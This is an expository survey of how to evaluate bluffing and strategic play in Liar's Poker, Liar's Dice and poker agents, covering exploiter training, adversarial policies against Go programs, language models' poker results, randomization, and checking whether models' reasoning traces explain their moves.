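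These logs can show when a balance between bids and challenges has little to do with judgement. In Liar's Dice, the model Mistral's move depended only on the current bid in 60% to 64% of its decisions, regardless of its own die or the earlier bidding. Such a player's share of wins by bid is very weak evidence of how it judges its hand. Some of this rigidity came from a setting that made the models always give their most likely answer, so Kingston and colleagues recommend repeating the test with a different setting.

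An evaluator can also use the logs to score a move without waiting to see who wins. Kingston and colleagues calculated how often each model's move in Liar's Dice was worth within 0.01 units of the best available move, assuming near-equilibrium play afterwards. The rates were 68% for Qwen, 57% for Mistral and 45% for OLMo. A reckless bid gets no credit under this measure just because it happens to be true. A clever move against a weak opponent may also go uncredited, because the calculation assumes the opponent plays well.

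For Liar's Poker, each row of the log should include the player's hand, the full history of bids and challenges, the player's position, the opponent's identity and version, and whether the move was a rebid. Given Solly's rebid rate in the three-player match, anywhere from zero to about 33 of its 45 final bids could have been rebids.

The log should also include two probabilities for each bid. One is the binomial chance that the bid is true given only the bidder's hand. The other also uses the earlier bids, which requires an explicit assumption about how the opponents bid. If Solly's 45 final bids had an average chance of 52% by the second measure, about 23 of them should have been true, and the other four successes would be due to luck or to errors in the assumption. If the average was 60%, Solly chose its bids well and succeeded about as often as expected.

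Evaluators can also vary the opponent on purpose. In *SAGE*, each agent played 60 games of Liar's Dice against each of six opponents, including a bluffer, an honest player, an aggressive challenger and a conservative challenger. The main results average over all six, but separate results for the two challengers are more informative. An agent with good judgement should bid more cautiously against the aggressive challenger and bluff more against the conservative one. If it bids the same way against both, any difference in its share of wins by bid comes from the opponents.

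A poor balance may not lower the agent's score in such a test. Provost and colleagues distinguish between moves that lose value even against a perfect opponent and good moves that a player makes too often or too rarely. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses every round to one who notices the habit. Similarly, an agent can break even against an equilibrium opponent while challenging too often in situations where an optimal player would mix challenges and raises. The agent loses value only when an opponent learns to make true bids in those situations.

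## Testing whether the bluffing can be exploited and whether it adapts

An agent can break even with experts and still have a habit that loses money once an opponent finds it. Researchers can look for such habits by training a second agent solely to beat the first. They can also change how the opponent plays and check whether the agent bluffs differently in response. Solly held up fairly well against opponents trained to beat it, but it cannot adapt because its policy stays fixed during play.

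### Training an opponent to beat Solly

A best-response test has three steps.

1. Freeze the agent so that its policy no longer changes.
2. Train a new agent, the exploiter, against the frozen one, rewarding it only for the units it wins.
3. Turn off the exploiter's experimentation and measure its winnings over many rounds.

Freezing the opponent makes the exploiter's task much easier than Solly's was. In self-play every policy keeps changing, so a bluff that works now may fail later. A frozen opponent chooses its moves with fixed probabilities, so the exploiter only has to learn which moves work best against it. The exploiter also doesn't need to randomize its own play, because a frozen opponent can't learn to predict it.

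Dewey and colleagues used deep Q-networks as exploiters, the same kind of learner as in the Leduc experiments. Each had three hidden layers of 64 units and trained for 1 million steps. They trained a separate exploiter for each seat, in case Solly was weaker in some seats. In the three-player game, two frozen copies of Solly filled the other seats. Every 5,000 steps the exploiter played 1,000 test rounds, and its reported score is the average of the last ten tests.

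The exploiter's score is a lower bound on exploitability. If an exploiter wins 12 units per 100 rounds, a perfect one would win at least that much, and possibly a lot more. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) measured how much a trained exploiter can miss, using games small enough to calculate the true best response. Its neural-network exploiters won 94% to 97% of the available winnings in Liar's Dice and 86% to 93% in Leduc poker, but only 69% in a simplified form of Texas hold'em against a player who always calls.

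Those exploiters also had an advantage over the ones that faced Solly. They could look up the frozen agent's policy, use it to work out which hands the agent probably held, and search ahead, while Solly's exploiters had to learn from the results of their own moves. Dewey and colleagues also tried an exploiter with hidden layers four times the size, and it won no more than the original. This makes it less likely that the original exploiter's network was too small, but both exploiters learned by the same method and could have missed the same weaknesses.

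A computer could probably find an exact answer for the two-player 3x3 game. The game's 18 possible bids can occur in about 24 million sequences, counting rebids, and the computer could look up Solly's response to each sequence with every possible hand.

### What the exploiters won

In the three-player game, the exploiters won about 1.0 unit a round from a version of Solly that had trained for only 10,000 steps. Against versions that had trained for much longer, they won about 0.25 units out of a possible two. The exploiters did about equally well in all three seats.

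Luck in the deal can't explain a score of 0.25, since the standard error over ten tests of 1,000 rounds each would be only about 0.015. A third copy of Solly in the exploiter's place would break even on average across the seats. The exploiter does better than that, so three copies of Solly are not in a Nash equilibrium.

The fall from 1.0 to 0.25 suggests that self-play removed most of Solly's worst weaknesses. It could also mean that the remaining ones were too hard to find in 1 million steps. Timbers and colleagues saw an extreme case of this second possibility in chess. Their exploiter learned to beat an early version of a chess agent but not the later versions, even though those were still much weaker than a strong chess program. They think the exploiter never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from.

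In the two-player 3x3 game, the exploiter won 12 units per 100 hands (standard error 3), while the expert humans won 4 (standard error 10). The exploiter's result is therefore much stronger evidence that Solly has a weakness. The exploiter also had far more opportunity to find one. The five humans played 20 hands each, whereas the exploiter's million steps came to 100,000 rounds even at ten moves a round.

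The exploiter may have learned to recognize Solly's strongest hands from its bids. With three of a kind, Solly won 70% of the time against the exploiter, compared with about 90% against GPT-4.1 and o3. The exploiter won 95% of the time with these hands. With two of a kind, the exploiter won 56% and Solly 45%. This smaller gap accounts for about two thirds of the overall difference between them because most hands are of this type.

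Solly's bluffing may also be part of the problem. In the two-player 3x3 games, its final bids were true less often against the exploiter than against any other opponent. An exploiter that challenged at the right times would produce this pattern, but so would one that raised whenever Solly made a good bid. To test whether the exploiter has found a flaw in Solly's bluffing, researchers could list the bids the exploiter challenges most often and use Solly's network to check whether Solly makes them too often with a weak hand.

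The three-player test doesn't measure how well two opponents could exploit Solly together, because it sets one exploiter against two copies of Solly. In the human match, Solly faced two people. Training two exploiters at once against a single Solly would be closer to that match, and together they might win more than 0.25 units a round.

### Strong agents with large weaknesses

A head-to-head result can hide a weakness much larger than Solly's. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent on Leduc poker by a standard method and played it against a near-equilibrium strategy. The agent lost 0.72 units a game, but a best response would have won about 2.4 against it, slightly more than against a player who chose moves at random. The near-equilibrium strategy won only 30% of that because it was not designed to exploit its opponent.

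The same researchers built a Go agent that learned by self-play and won every game against two established Go programs. Their exploiter still beat it reliably. The exploiter kept playing until the board was almost full, and the agent then passed, ending the game in a position it wrongly evaluated as a win. Human players would have removed the exploiter's dead stones and given the agent the game, but the computer's scoring rules counted those stones.

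*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that exploited a weakness in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo often failed to protect a ring-shaped group of its own stones from capture, which any human player would recognize as a blunder. The adversary won 97% of games against one version of KataGo, although amateurs could beat the adversary. One of the researchers learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

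KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to its training, and the new version never lost to the original adversary. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, retrained the adversary against the defended program and raised its win rate from zero to 92%, using only 8% as much computing as the defense. They then alternated attack and defense for nine rounds. The final program could beat the earlier adversaries, but a newly trained one won 81% of games against it, although that attack mostly failed when the program searched more deeply. A program with a different type of neural network also lost 78% of its games to an adapted version of the attack.

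Defending against a known attack was therefore easy, but it gave little protection against new ones. If Dewey and colleagues trained an improved Solly, they would have to train new exploiters against it, because a good result against the old ones would be very weak evidence that it could withstand new ones.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause, because an agent that meets only copies of itself may never explore the positions where it is weak. Solly also learned by self-play, but it uses the same algorithm as DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego that they name as an example of an approach that might do better. Solly's two-player exploiter won only about 56% of hands, so it found no weakness as damaging as KataGo's blind spot. Luck in the deal explains only part of the difference, since a player who never challenges can lose almost every round.

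### Changing the opponent

The best-response test measures how much an agent loses because of a habit, but not whether the agent would drop the habit after repeated losses. A simple way to test this is to replace an opponent who always challenges with one who never does.

Suppose Ben holds 1, 1, 2 and bids first in a two-player 3x3 round. If Ana always challenges, he should bid "two 1s", ask for a count and win. Bluffing could only hurt him. If Ana never challenges, he should open with "four 2s", which has a 4% chance of being true. She has to raise, and given his hand, the only higher bid that can be true is "five 1s", which requires her to hold three 1s. He challenges whatever she bids and almost always wins.

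Ben's best bluffing rate with this hand therefore goes from zero to 100%. His bid of "four 2s" doesn't fool Ana, because she would have raised any bid. The test shows whether an agent has noticed how its opponent plays. An agent could pass it with a simple rule, such as bluffing less after each challenge.

Opening bids can show whether an agent adapts to its opponent, because nothing has happened yet in the round. Comparing overall bluffing rates would be misleading, because the opponent affects which situations an agent faces, as Solly's final bids showed. With a given hand and seat, Solly opens with the same probabilities against everyone. If another agent's opening bids with a given hand and seat change by more than chance would explain, it must be using information from earlier rounds.

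Extreme opponents also make the test easy. An opponent who always challenges is 32 times as likely to make five challenges in a row as one who challenges half of an agent's bids. An agent would need about 190 bids to have a good chance of distinguishing a player who challenges 60% of the time from one who challenges 50%. Passing the test against extreme opponents is therefore weak evidence that an agent would notice the habits of real players.

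*Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) tried something similar in Texas hold'em. Six language models shared tables with a program that bet everything whenever it could and another that always folded. All six models made money, and they folded 80% to 90% of the time, more than they had without these programs at the table. The extra folding isn't necessarily adaptation, because a sensible player with no memory would also fold most hands against such large bets. Comparing the models' early hands with their later ones would be a better test of adaptation.

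### Agents designed to exploit their opponents

*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) presents a poker agent that uses its opponent's past behavior. Its neural network receives the visible cards, the betting in the current hand, and a record of all previous hands against the same opponent. One part of the network summarizes each past hand, and another looks for patterns across the summaries.

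In training, the agent played strong past versions of itself, a wider selection of past versions, and a set of scripted weak players. The scripted players in Leduc included one that always called, one that nearly always folded, and one that nearly always raised. To measure how much the record helped, the researchers tested the same trained agent with the record hidden. The table gives the agent's winnings in big blinds per hand.

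| Opponents | With the record | Record hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc, seen in training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Leduc, new | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Kuhn poker, seen in training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Kuhn poker, new | 0.10 | 0.03 |

About half of the agent's winnings in Leduc depended on the record. The agent did just as well against new opponents, so it had not simply memorized the ones from training. However, several of the new opponents were milder versions of types it had trained against.

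Hiding the record could exaggerate the record's value, because the network had learned to rely on it. Murgoci and colleagues argue that the gap is instead a lower bound, since even without the record the agent won more than equilibrium play would in Leduc. A separate agent trained with neither the record nor the scripted players won about 0.5 big blinds a hand in Leduc, close to the figure with the record hidden, so the estimate for that game seems reasonable.

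These results measure winnings, but bluffing rates would be more useful here. One of the new Kuhn opponents would be well suited to measuring them because it switches between two styles every 50 hands. In one style it calls every bet unless it has the lowest card, so a bluff with the lowest card always fails. In the other it folds to every bet, so the same bluff always works. Plotting the agent's bluffing rate around each switch would show whether the agent adapts and how many hands it takes.

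An agent can also have good information about its opponent and use it badly. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained an agent for Leduc, first to predict its opponents' moves and then to exploit them. Against the most reckless opponent, it won 0.82 big blinds a hand more than equilibrium play did. Against an opponent that called somewhat too often, it won 0.17 less than equilibrium play did. The agent's inputs included running totals of how often the opponent folded, called and raised, but Caen and colleagues suggest that it still bluffed too much against a player who rarely folded.

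### Language models that take notes

Language models can keep notes on their opponents that researchers can read. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 play Texas hold'em in 20 sessions of up to 100 hands. In half the sessions, the agents could save notes between hands. Another copy of the model graded the notes from 0 (nothing specific about an opponent) to 5 (reasoning about what the opponent thought of the agent). Every session with notes reached at least level 2, and the other sessions all scored 0.

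The researchers also distinguished ordinary bluffs from targeted bluffs, which an agent made because it expected a particular opponent to fold. Agents made ordinary bluffs in 14% to 25% of hands, with or without notes. They made targeted bluffs in 18% of hands when they had both notes and poker advice, in 12% when they had only notes, and never when they had no notes.

Part of this contrast comes from the method. An agent that cannot save notes leaves the grader nothing to read, so its score of zero is weak evidence that it wasn't tracking its opponents. The agents' moves are better evidence, but the results from them are less conclusive. Agents with notes changed their play about twice as much after first labeling an opponent as agents without notes did around an arbitrary point, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.26).

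The notes were not very accurate either. Lin and Hou checked 56 labels, and only 55% were right about how the opponent differed from the others, which is close to guessing. Stronger labels did tend to describe more unusual opponents. All three players were copies of the same model, so there may have been few real differences to find. We can't tell from the winnings whether notes helped, because either everyone at the table had them or nobody did.

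Singla and colleagues tested whether notes from an earlier session helped the models. GPT-5.4 gained about 115 chips a session, Kimi K2 lost 109 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 43. With ten paired sessions per model, none of these differences was statistically significant.

Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, collected far more data, with ten models playing 900,000 hands of two-player Texas hold'em. They divided the matches into 100-hand episodes and gave each model the full history of the episode. They also revealed both players' cards after every hand, so the models could see when an opponent had bluffed. In the prompt, they instructed the models to start from equilibrium play and depart from it only to exploit an opponent.

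GPT-5.2 had a winning record against every other model, but that could reflect general skill rather than adaptation. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues released the full records, which would allow a more direct test of adaptation. When an opponent opened with a raise, Gemini 3 Pro folded 44% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 8%. A model that adapts should therefore raise with more weak hands as an episode against Gemini 3 Pro goes on, and with fewer as an episode against GPT-5.2 goes on.

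*EpiAgent* (2026) has the model label its opponent as balanced, aggressive, conservative or a "calling station" (a player who calls almost everything) before planning a move. If the opponent is a scripted program, researchers know which label is right, so they could distinguish a model that misjudges a calling station from one that identifies it correctly and bluffs anyway.

### The cost of adapting

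An agent that departs from equilibrium to exploit one opponent becomes easier for another to exploit. In the game with two digits, Ben could win 0.5 units a round on average by exploiting an honest Ana, but he would lose as much if she had set a trap.

Ben can reduce the risk by playing the safe rule most of the time. Exploiting Ana in a randomly chosen fifth of rounds gains him 0.1 units a round if she is honest and loses him 0.1 if she has set the trap. The possible gain and loss shrink together, so exploiting her is worthwhile only if he thinks she is more likely to be honest than to have set the trap.

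Caen and colleagues built a similar compromise into their agent's training. It learned to exploit very weak opponents as fully as possible and to stay closer to equilibrium against stronger ones. Against an equilibrium opponent, it won 0.05 big blinds a hand less than equilibrium play did. In a shorter test, a version trained to exploit every opponent as fully as possible had about twice that shortfall, and its average gain against the weak opponents was similar.

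AlphaExploitem also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium opponent in Leduc. But neither result shows that these agents are hard to exploit, because an equilibrium opponent does not adjust its play to exploit weaknesses.

A better test would be to train an exploiter against the adaptive agent, freezing the agent's network but letting it keep its record of past hands. The exploiter would play whole sessions and try to maximize its total winnings. In Liar's Poker, it might learn to bid honestly for 50 hands, until the agent treated its bids as honest, and then bluff. This would not work on Solly, which keeps no record of past hands. But for the same reason, Solly would keep losing about 12 units per 100 hands to its two-player exploiter, however long they played.

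## Testing language models and reading the reasoning behind their bids

Language models write out reasons for their moves, so researchers can compare the two. In 2025, Dewey and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and o3 each play 1,000 rounds of the two-player 3x3 game against Solly. Both models lost. They reasoned mostly about the odds and generally assumed nobody was bluffing.

### The matches with Solly

The researchers gave each model the Salomon rules and told it to play with rebids. They dealt it a random hand every round and afterward told it the count, the winner, and whether a bid or a challenge had won. They restarted the conversation every 100 rounds, so a model near the end of a batch could use more than 90 earlier results against the same opponent.

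They also wrote a simple baseline program. It calculates the odds for each legal move using only its own hand and picks the move with the highest expected value, or the lowest such move if several tie. It has no rule for bluffing and ignores any information in the other player's bids.

| Player | Units won per 100 rounds against Solly | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | −9 | 3 |
| Baseline program | −16 | 3 |
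| GPT-4.1 | −19 | 3 |

If o3 and GPT-4.1 were equally good, luck would produce a gap of ten units or more only about 2% of the time. The evidence that o3 was better than the baseline is weaker, because luck would produce a gap of seven units about 10% of the time. The gap between GPT-4.1 and the baseline was too small to tell which was better.

The baseline plays badly because it values each bid as if the round ended there. When it holds a 1, the bid "one 1" is certain to be true, so the program opens with it, even though Solly can easily raise. It opens with "one 2" when it has a 2 but no 1, and with "one 3" only when it holds three 3s, so that last opening reveals its entire hand. In the two-digit game from earlier, this program would play as the honest opener, who wins only a quarter of rounds against the best reply.

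According to Dewey and colleagues, both language models played much like the baseline. Both estimated the chances for the unseen digits, chose their moves deterministically and assumed that bids were truthful. The o3 model compared expected values, while GPT-4.1 was vague about probability and did not report calculating binomial probabilities. The researchers think this explains why o3 did better. Some of their evidence comes from summaries of the models' reasoning, which may leave out steps that mattered.

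Neither model looked for patterns in Solly's past play or considered that a bluff might help in later rounds. Dewey and colleagues see these omissions and the models' deterministic play as weaknesses. But being predictable did not hurt the models against Solly, which does not learn during play. They must have lost because they chose worse moves than others available to them, and an opponent that studied their play might have won by more.

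The researchers also had o3 play 50 hands against the expert humans, who knew only that they were facing a different agent. The humans did better than they had against Solly. With so few hands, the standard error is about 14 units per 100, so this is only weak evidence that people can exploit o3 more easily than Solly.

GPT-4.1 never used the rebid. Suppose it holds 1, 1, 2 and bids "three 1s", which has a 70% chance of being true. If Solly challenges only when it has no 1s, a challenge means that the bid is false and that Solly's digits are all 2s and 3s. "Three 2s" then has a 50% chance of being true, so rebidding turns a certain loss into an even chance if Solly challenges again. The model can't find this option by calculating from its own digits alone, because it also has to use the challenge as information about Solly's hand.

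Dewey and colleagues speculate that the models learned to play cautiously from poker advice in their training data. They suggest prompting a model to consider bluffing, or to think about how others might interpret its bids. If such a prompt made o3 bluff well, the original result would reflect what o3 tried to do more than its ability to bluff.

### Two copies of o3 at one table

In the three-player test described earlier, one copy of o3 won 15 units per 100 rounds and the other lost 12. The winning copy moved right after the other copy and just before Solly.

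Suppose Ana and Ben are the two copies, and the order of play is Ana, Ben, Solly. Ana holds 1, 3, 3 and honestly opens with "two 3s". Ben holds 1, 2, 3. Based on his hand alone, "four 3s" has a 32% chance of being true. If he assumes that Ana has exactly two 3s, Solly needs to hold at least one, and the chance rises to 70%. Solly also hears Ana's bid, but Ben can act on it first.

Ana is worse off because she moves right after Solly. If Solly bids "three 2s" without holding any 2s, Ana treats the bid as honest and misjudges the odds. In any seating of these three players, one copy of o3 moves right after Solly, and the second copy moves right after the first.

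The help was therefore mostly one-sided. Together, the two copies took only three units from Solly, and most of the winner's profit came from the other copy. Even over 1,000 rounds, a three-player score has a standard error of almost five units per 100, so Solly's small loss could be luck. The 27-unit gap between the two identical models is more striking, and is consistent with one of them receiving better information.

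### Giving a model Solly's move probabilities

Dewey and colleagues suggest that sharing the probabilities from Solly's network with language models might help train the models to play better. A researcher could also show a model the probabilities before each move and see whether its results improve.

An improvement would show that the model could use good advice, but not that it understood the advice. A program with no concept of bluffing would break even with Solly over both seats if it picked moves at random using Solly's own probabilities. Another such program that always picked Solly's most likely move might do about as well, because every move that an exact equilibrium strategy uses has the same value against that strategy. Solly is only close to an equilibrium, so the second program could win or lose a little.

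Beating Solly would be more interesting, since a model that only copied it would not be expected to win. Solly can be beaten, because the trained exploiter won 12 units per 100 hands against it. But a short match could easily mislead, since the standard error over 200 two-player rounds would be about seven units per 100. If five models exactly as good as Solly each played a match of that length, there would be a 58% chance that at least one finished seven or more units per 100 ahead.

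A fair test would compare each guided model with the two copying programs and with the same model playing unguided. Researchers could also scramble the probabilities to see whether the model notices that the advice is bad. Most usefully, since they know Solly's policy exactly, they could list every move where the model departed from Solly's advice and calculate what each departure gained.

*SAGE* includes some of these comparisons for a small version of Liar's Dice, in which each player has two three-sided dice and ones are wild. Each agent played 360 games against the six types of opponent described earlier, winning or losing one point per game.

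| Agent | Average points per game |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | +0.22 |
| Language model shown equilibrium probabilities | +0.39 |
| Equilibrium policy alone | +0.37 |
| Full SAGE method | +0.49 |

The model improved when it could see the equilibrium probabilities, but it did no better than the equilibrium policy alone. The 0.03-point difference could easily be luck. The full method also gives the model an estimate of the opponent's style and some hypotheses drawn from past games. With this method, the model scored 0.13 points more than the equilibrium policy, nearly two standard errors, so it may have contributed something beyond the advice.

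### How newer models do in poker

GPT-4.1 and o3 are 2025 models, and researchers have tested many later ones on poker. In the GTO Wizard Benchmark of March 2026, Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against a strong program that approximates equilibrium play. The models received each hand's history as text and had no calculators or other tools. The scores below are in big blinds per 100 hands, adjusted for luck with AIVAT.

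| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 ± 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 4.5 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 ± 15.1 |
| Program that always folds when it can't check | −64.6 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | −64.9 ± 15.0 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 |
| Program that moves at random | −284.9 ± 30.0 |

The top three are too close to rank. Models improved rapidly from GPT-4 to GPT-5.3, but even the best one lost by a wide margin in a game where a strong professional typically wins about five big blinds per 100 hands. Grok 4 and GPT-4o did about as well as a program that folds almost everything. Extra thinking time made little difference at the top. GPT-5.3 scored −18.2 at its lower "high" setting, which cost about a quarter as much to run.

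Provost and colleagues wrote on the benchmark's leaderboard page, still current in June 2026, that no language model had won. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any in the table and may play much better.

Results against a single opponent can be misleading, so it helps to compare models in games against each other. Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, last updated in December 2025, had 17 models play 20,000 hands at ten-player tables. GPT-5.2 finished first while playing many hands with steady aggression, and Gemini 3 Flash finished third with a tight, quiet style. Grok 4.1 Fast was the most aggressive, betting or raising in 57% of its decisions after the first shared cards were dealt. No style was clearly best, so how much a model bet and bluffed was a poor guide to its strength.

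Luck was also a serious problem in these games, since a model could finish first in one seating and go out early in another. To reduce the effect of luck, Vals AI dealt the same cards repeatedly with the players in different seats.

Singla and colleagues scored the seven models in *Poker Arena* on nine abilities, including bluffing, opponent reading and composure after bad luck. Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips by far, with a profit of $15,730 in play money over 1,000 hands, but ranked fifth on average score. Grok 4 had the best average and finished second in chips. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.57, which is not statistically significant with only seven models (p = 0.18). Either the nine scores miss much of what wins chips, or 1,000 hands were too few to find the best player, and the experiment can't show which.

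The bargaining game *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) shows more clearly when models bluff. Four players collect sets of animal cards through auctions and trades. A player who wants an opponent's animal offers money cards face down. The opponent can accept without looking or make a hidden counteroffer, in which case the higher offer wins. Some money cards are worth nothing, so a player can bluff by offering only those.

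Müller and Müller ran 242 games with seven low-cost models at a low reasoning setting and three programs that follow fixed rules. Better players did not always bluff less. The best player, Gemini 3 Flash, bluffed in 8.8% of its offers, while the second-best, a program called TrackerAgent, bluffed in 27.0%. The worst player, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, bluffed in 25.7%.

The choice of opponent seems to matter more than how often a model bluffs. TrackerAgent tracks how much money its opponents probably have and adjusts its offers accordingly. Gemini 3 Flash offered worthless cards to opponents who were broke and large sums to those who could afford to compete. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite sometimes spent all its money in auctions and then started a trade anyway. In one game it tried to win a goose with no money, and its opponent could beat the offer with ten coins. Such an offer looks like a bluff, but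 the model had nothing else to offer.

An agent can play well without writing long explanations. TrackerAgent beat six of the seven models without producing any reasoning. Among the models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite finished third overall while writing only about 80 tokens (short pieces of text) per turn, compared with about 1,500 for Gemini 3 Flash.

### Can models randomize?

The models in the GTO Wizard Benchmark randomized their moves much less than the equilibrium program did. For example, when the opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its strongest hands and called with almost every other hand it played, so an observant opponent could fold whenever it raised again. Provost and colleagues found that the models looked for the best move with the hand they held, without considering how they would play the other hands they might have had.

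An equilibrium opponent does not exploit such habits, so GPT-5.3's loss of 16 big blinds per 100 hands must come from other mistakes. A program that learned to exploit GPT-5.3 might win much more.

Singla and colleagues score "strategic mixing" by how varied a model's actions are in a given seat and betting round. A model that always raises with strong hands and always folds weak ones would score fairly high, even though it never randomizes. To measure mixing properly, researchers need to give the model the same hand and history repeatedly and record how often it chooses each move.

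A model might also fail to mix because it doesn't realize that it should randomize, or because it realizes this but can't produce random choices. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, separated these problems with a game based on an old Chinese story about horse racing. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In each round, both players secretly choose a horse they have not used yet. The player with the faster horse wins a point, and the players split the point if they tie.

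Choosing uniformly at random is an equilibrium in this game. If one player's horses come out in random order, each of the other player's horses is equally likely to meet any of them, so no plan does better than another. Before each choice, the software privately suggested a random horse to each model, so a model could randomize just by accepting the suggestions.

To judge whether a model was doing so, Yang compared two hypotheses. One is that the model usually follows the suggestion, and the other is that it ignores the suggestion and matches it only by chance. When n horses remain, each choice multiplies the odds in favor of the first hypothesis by

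0.6n + 0.4 if the model chooses the suggested horse, and 0.4 if it does not.

With seven horses left, following the suggestion multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis over the second by 4.6. If only one horse is left, the model has no choice, so following the suggestion doesn't change the odds.

Yang tested five 2025 models, running ten seven-round tournaments for each pairing. The two weaker models, GPT-4.1-mini and Doubao 1.5 Pro, rarely followed the suggestions, whatever their instructions. The stronger ones (GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) followed them much more when the prompt stated that choosing at random was the equilibrium. They did this mostly against each other, but when they faced the weaker models, they chose their own horses and exploited their opponents' predictable play.

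The strong models' behavior is sensible, since randomizing protects a player without exploiting anyone. But the prompt gave them the answer, so their use of the suggestions doesn't show that they could have found it themselves. When the prompt instead presented the story and encouraged clever play, o4-mini first guessed that random choice was the equilibrium, then doubted it. The test would also fail to detect a model that randomized in its own way and ignored the suggestions.

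The same method would work for Liar's Poker. A researcher could ask a model to give a probability for each legal move, then supply a random number from 1 to 100 for the model to use in choosing its move. The researcher could then check whether the stated probabilities show an intention to mix bluffs with honest bids, and whether the model's moves carry it out.

### Why fluent reasoning is weak evidence

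Reasoning can sound good without leading to good play. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on two forms of poker. In one of them, Leduc, every model lost chips over 100 games to an agent trained with a fast version of counterfactual regret minimization. GPT-4o and o4-mini lost eight chips each, and the small model Qwen2.5-3B lost 114.

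The researchers then had GPT-4.1-mini grade 20 reasoning traces from each of five models. It gave each trace a score from 0 to 2 for using sound strategic principles, for getting the facts right, and for choosing a move that followed from the reasoning. These are the average scores in Leduc:

| Model | Principles | Facts | Move follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.53 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.03 | 1.23 | 1.78 |
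| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.87 |
| o4-mini | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.85 |

Lin and colleagues emphasize what they call a "knowing–doing gap", in which a model reasons well but then doesn't act on its conclusion. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B concluded that a three and a ten were too weak to play, and then raised. But for most of the models this was the smallest of the three problems. Qwen2.5-3B usually acted on its reasoning, but it almost always had the facts wrong. GPT-4o also made a factual mistake when it dismissed a king and a ten as weak, although the hand had about a 60% chance of winning.

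The grades are based on only twenty traces per model, and GPT-4.1-mini graded its own traces along with the others. However, the researchers checked its grades against human judgment and found that they agreed well.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B, first on about 5,000 examples of expert-style reasoning and then with rewards based on regret. The model learned to write like an expert faster than it learned to play well. Its score for principles in Leduc rose from 0.95 to 1.93, higher than o4-mini's, but its score for facts rose only from 0.86 to 1.06. It still lost 34 chips to the regret-trained agent, while o4-mini lost eight.

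When the researchers instead trained the model to consult poker-solving software, it lost only three chips, and its traces received nearly perfect grades. Both the moves and the numbers in the explanation came from the software. A good trace from such a model shows that it can report a calculation accurately, but not that it could have worked out the strategy itself.

Even very successful play can come with faulty reasoning. Vals AI published a trace from a hand in which a model with two aces won 467 chips. The model described a bet of 150 chips as about a third of its stack, but also wrote that the bet would leave it with 59. By those numbers, it was betting almost three quarters of its stack.

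### How to check a trace

A researcher who wants to know whether a trace explains a bluff can check it in three steps.

1. **Look for the opponent's beliefs.** "This bid has a 65% chance" is only about the odds. "My opponent probably has two 3s" is about the opponent's hand. "My opponent will think I have two 3s" is about what the opponent believes, which is what a bluff depends on.
2. **Check that the move follows.** Verify the hand, the legal moves and the arithmetic, then ask whether the stated reasons favor the chosen move over the alternatives.
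3. **Remove the reason and replay the position.** Keep the hand and the bidding the same, but take away or reverse the information the model cited. If the reason mattered, the model should choose the move less often.

*SAGE* includes a bluff in Leduc that passes the first two checks. The model held a jack, the public card was a king, and both players had checked so far. The equilibrium advice was to check 99.3% of the time, but the model bet and won the pot. It had written that the bet could represent a king or a pair and that a very tight opponent would probably fold.

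However, the reason was weaker than it sounded, because the model treated the opponent's most likely style as well established. The method had sorted the opponent into the tightest of six styles, but that style had a probability of only 17.6%, barely more than the 16.7% it would have if all six were equally likely. The next most likely style had 17.3%.

A researcher could test whether the label caused the bluff by replaying the hand with the opponent labeled as someone who calls nearly every bet. A model acting on its stated reason should then check. If it kept betting and gave a new justification, its original explanation was probably not the real cause.

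In a second example, from Liar's Dice, the equilibrium advice was to bid "three 3s" 31% of the time and "two 3s" 29% of the time. The model bid "two 3s", reasoning that a cautious opponent would raise by one step instead of challenging. The opponent raised to "three 1s", and the model challenged and won. This reasoning also sounds convincing, but a player following the equilibrium would have made the same bid almost a third of the time. An equilibrium player would almost never make the bet with the jack, so that bet is stronger evidence that the opponent's style affected the model's move.

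One replay is not enough, because a model may reason differently each time. *SAGE* shows a case in which a model's estimate of an opponent's next move ranged from 10% to 90% in the same position. If a model bluffs 80% of the time with the original information and 50% of the time without it, a researcher would need about 40 replays of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Removing an irrelevant detail is also a useful control, in case any edit to the prompt affects the move.

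*SAGE* ran a similar test on a larger scale, removing the estimates of the opponent's style from the whole method. The average score fell by only 0.06 points a game in Liar's Dice, which could be luck, and by 0.97 points in Goofspiel, a game of simultaneous secret bids. The method also identified its opponents more reliably in Goofspiel, while in Liar's Dice it often mistook the cautious type for one that moved at random. Average scores don't show which moves changed, so they are not a substitute for replaying individual positions.

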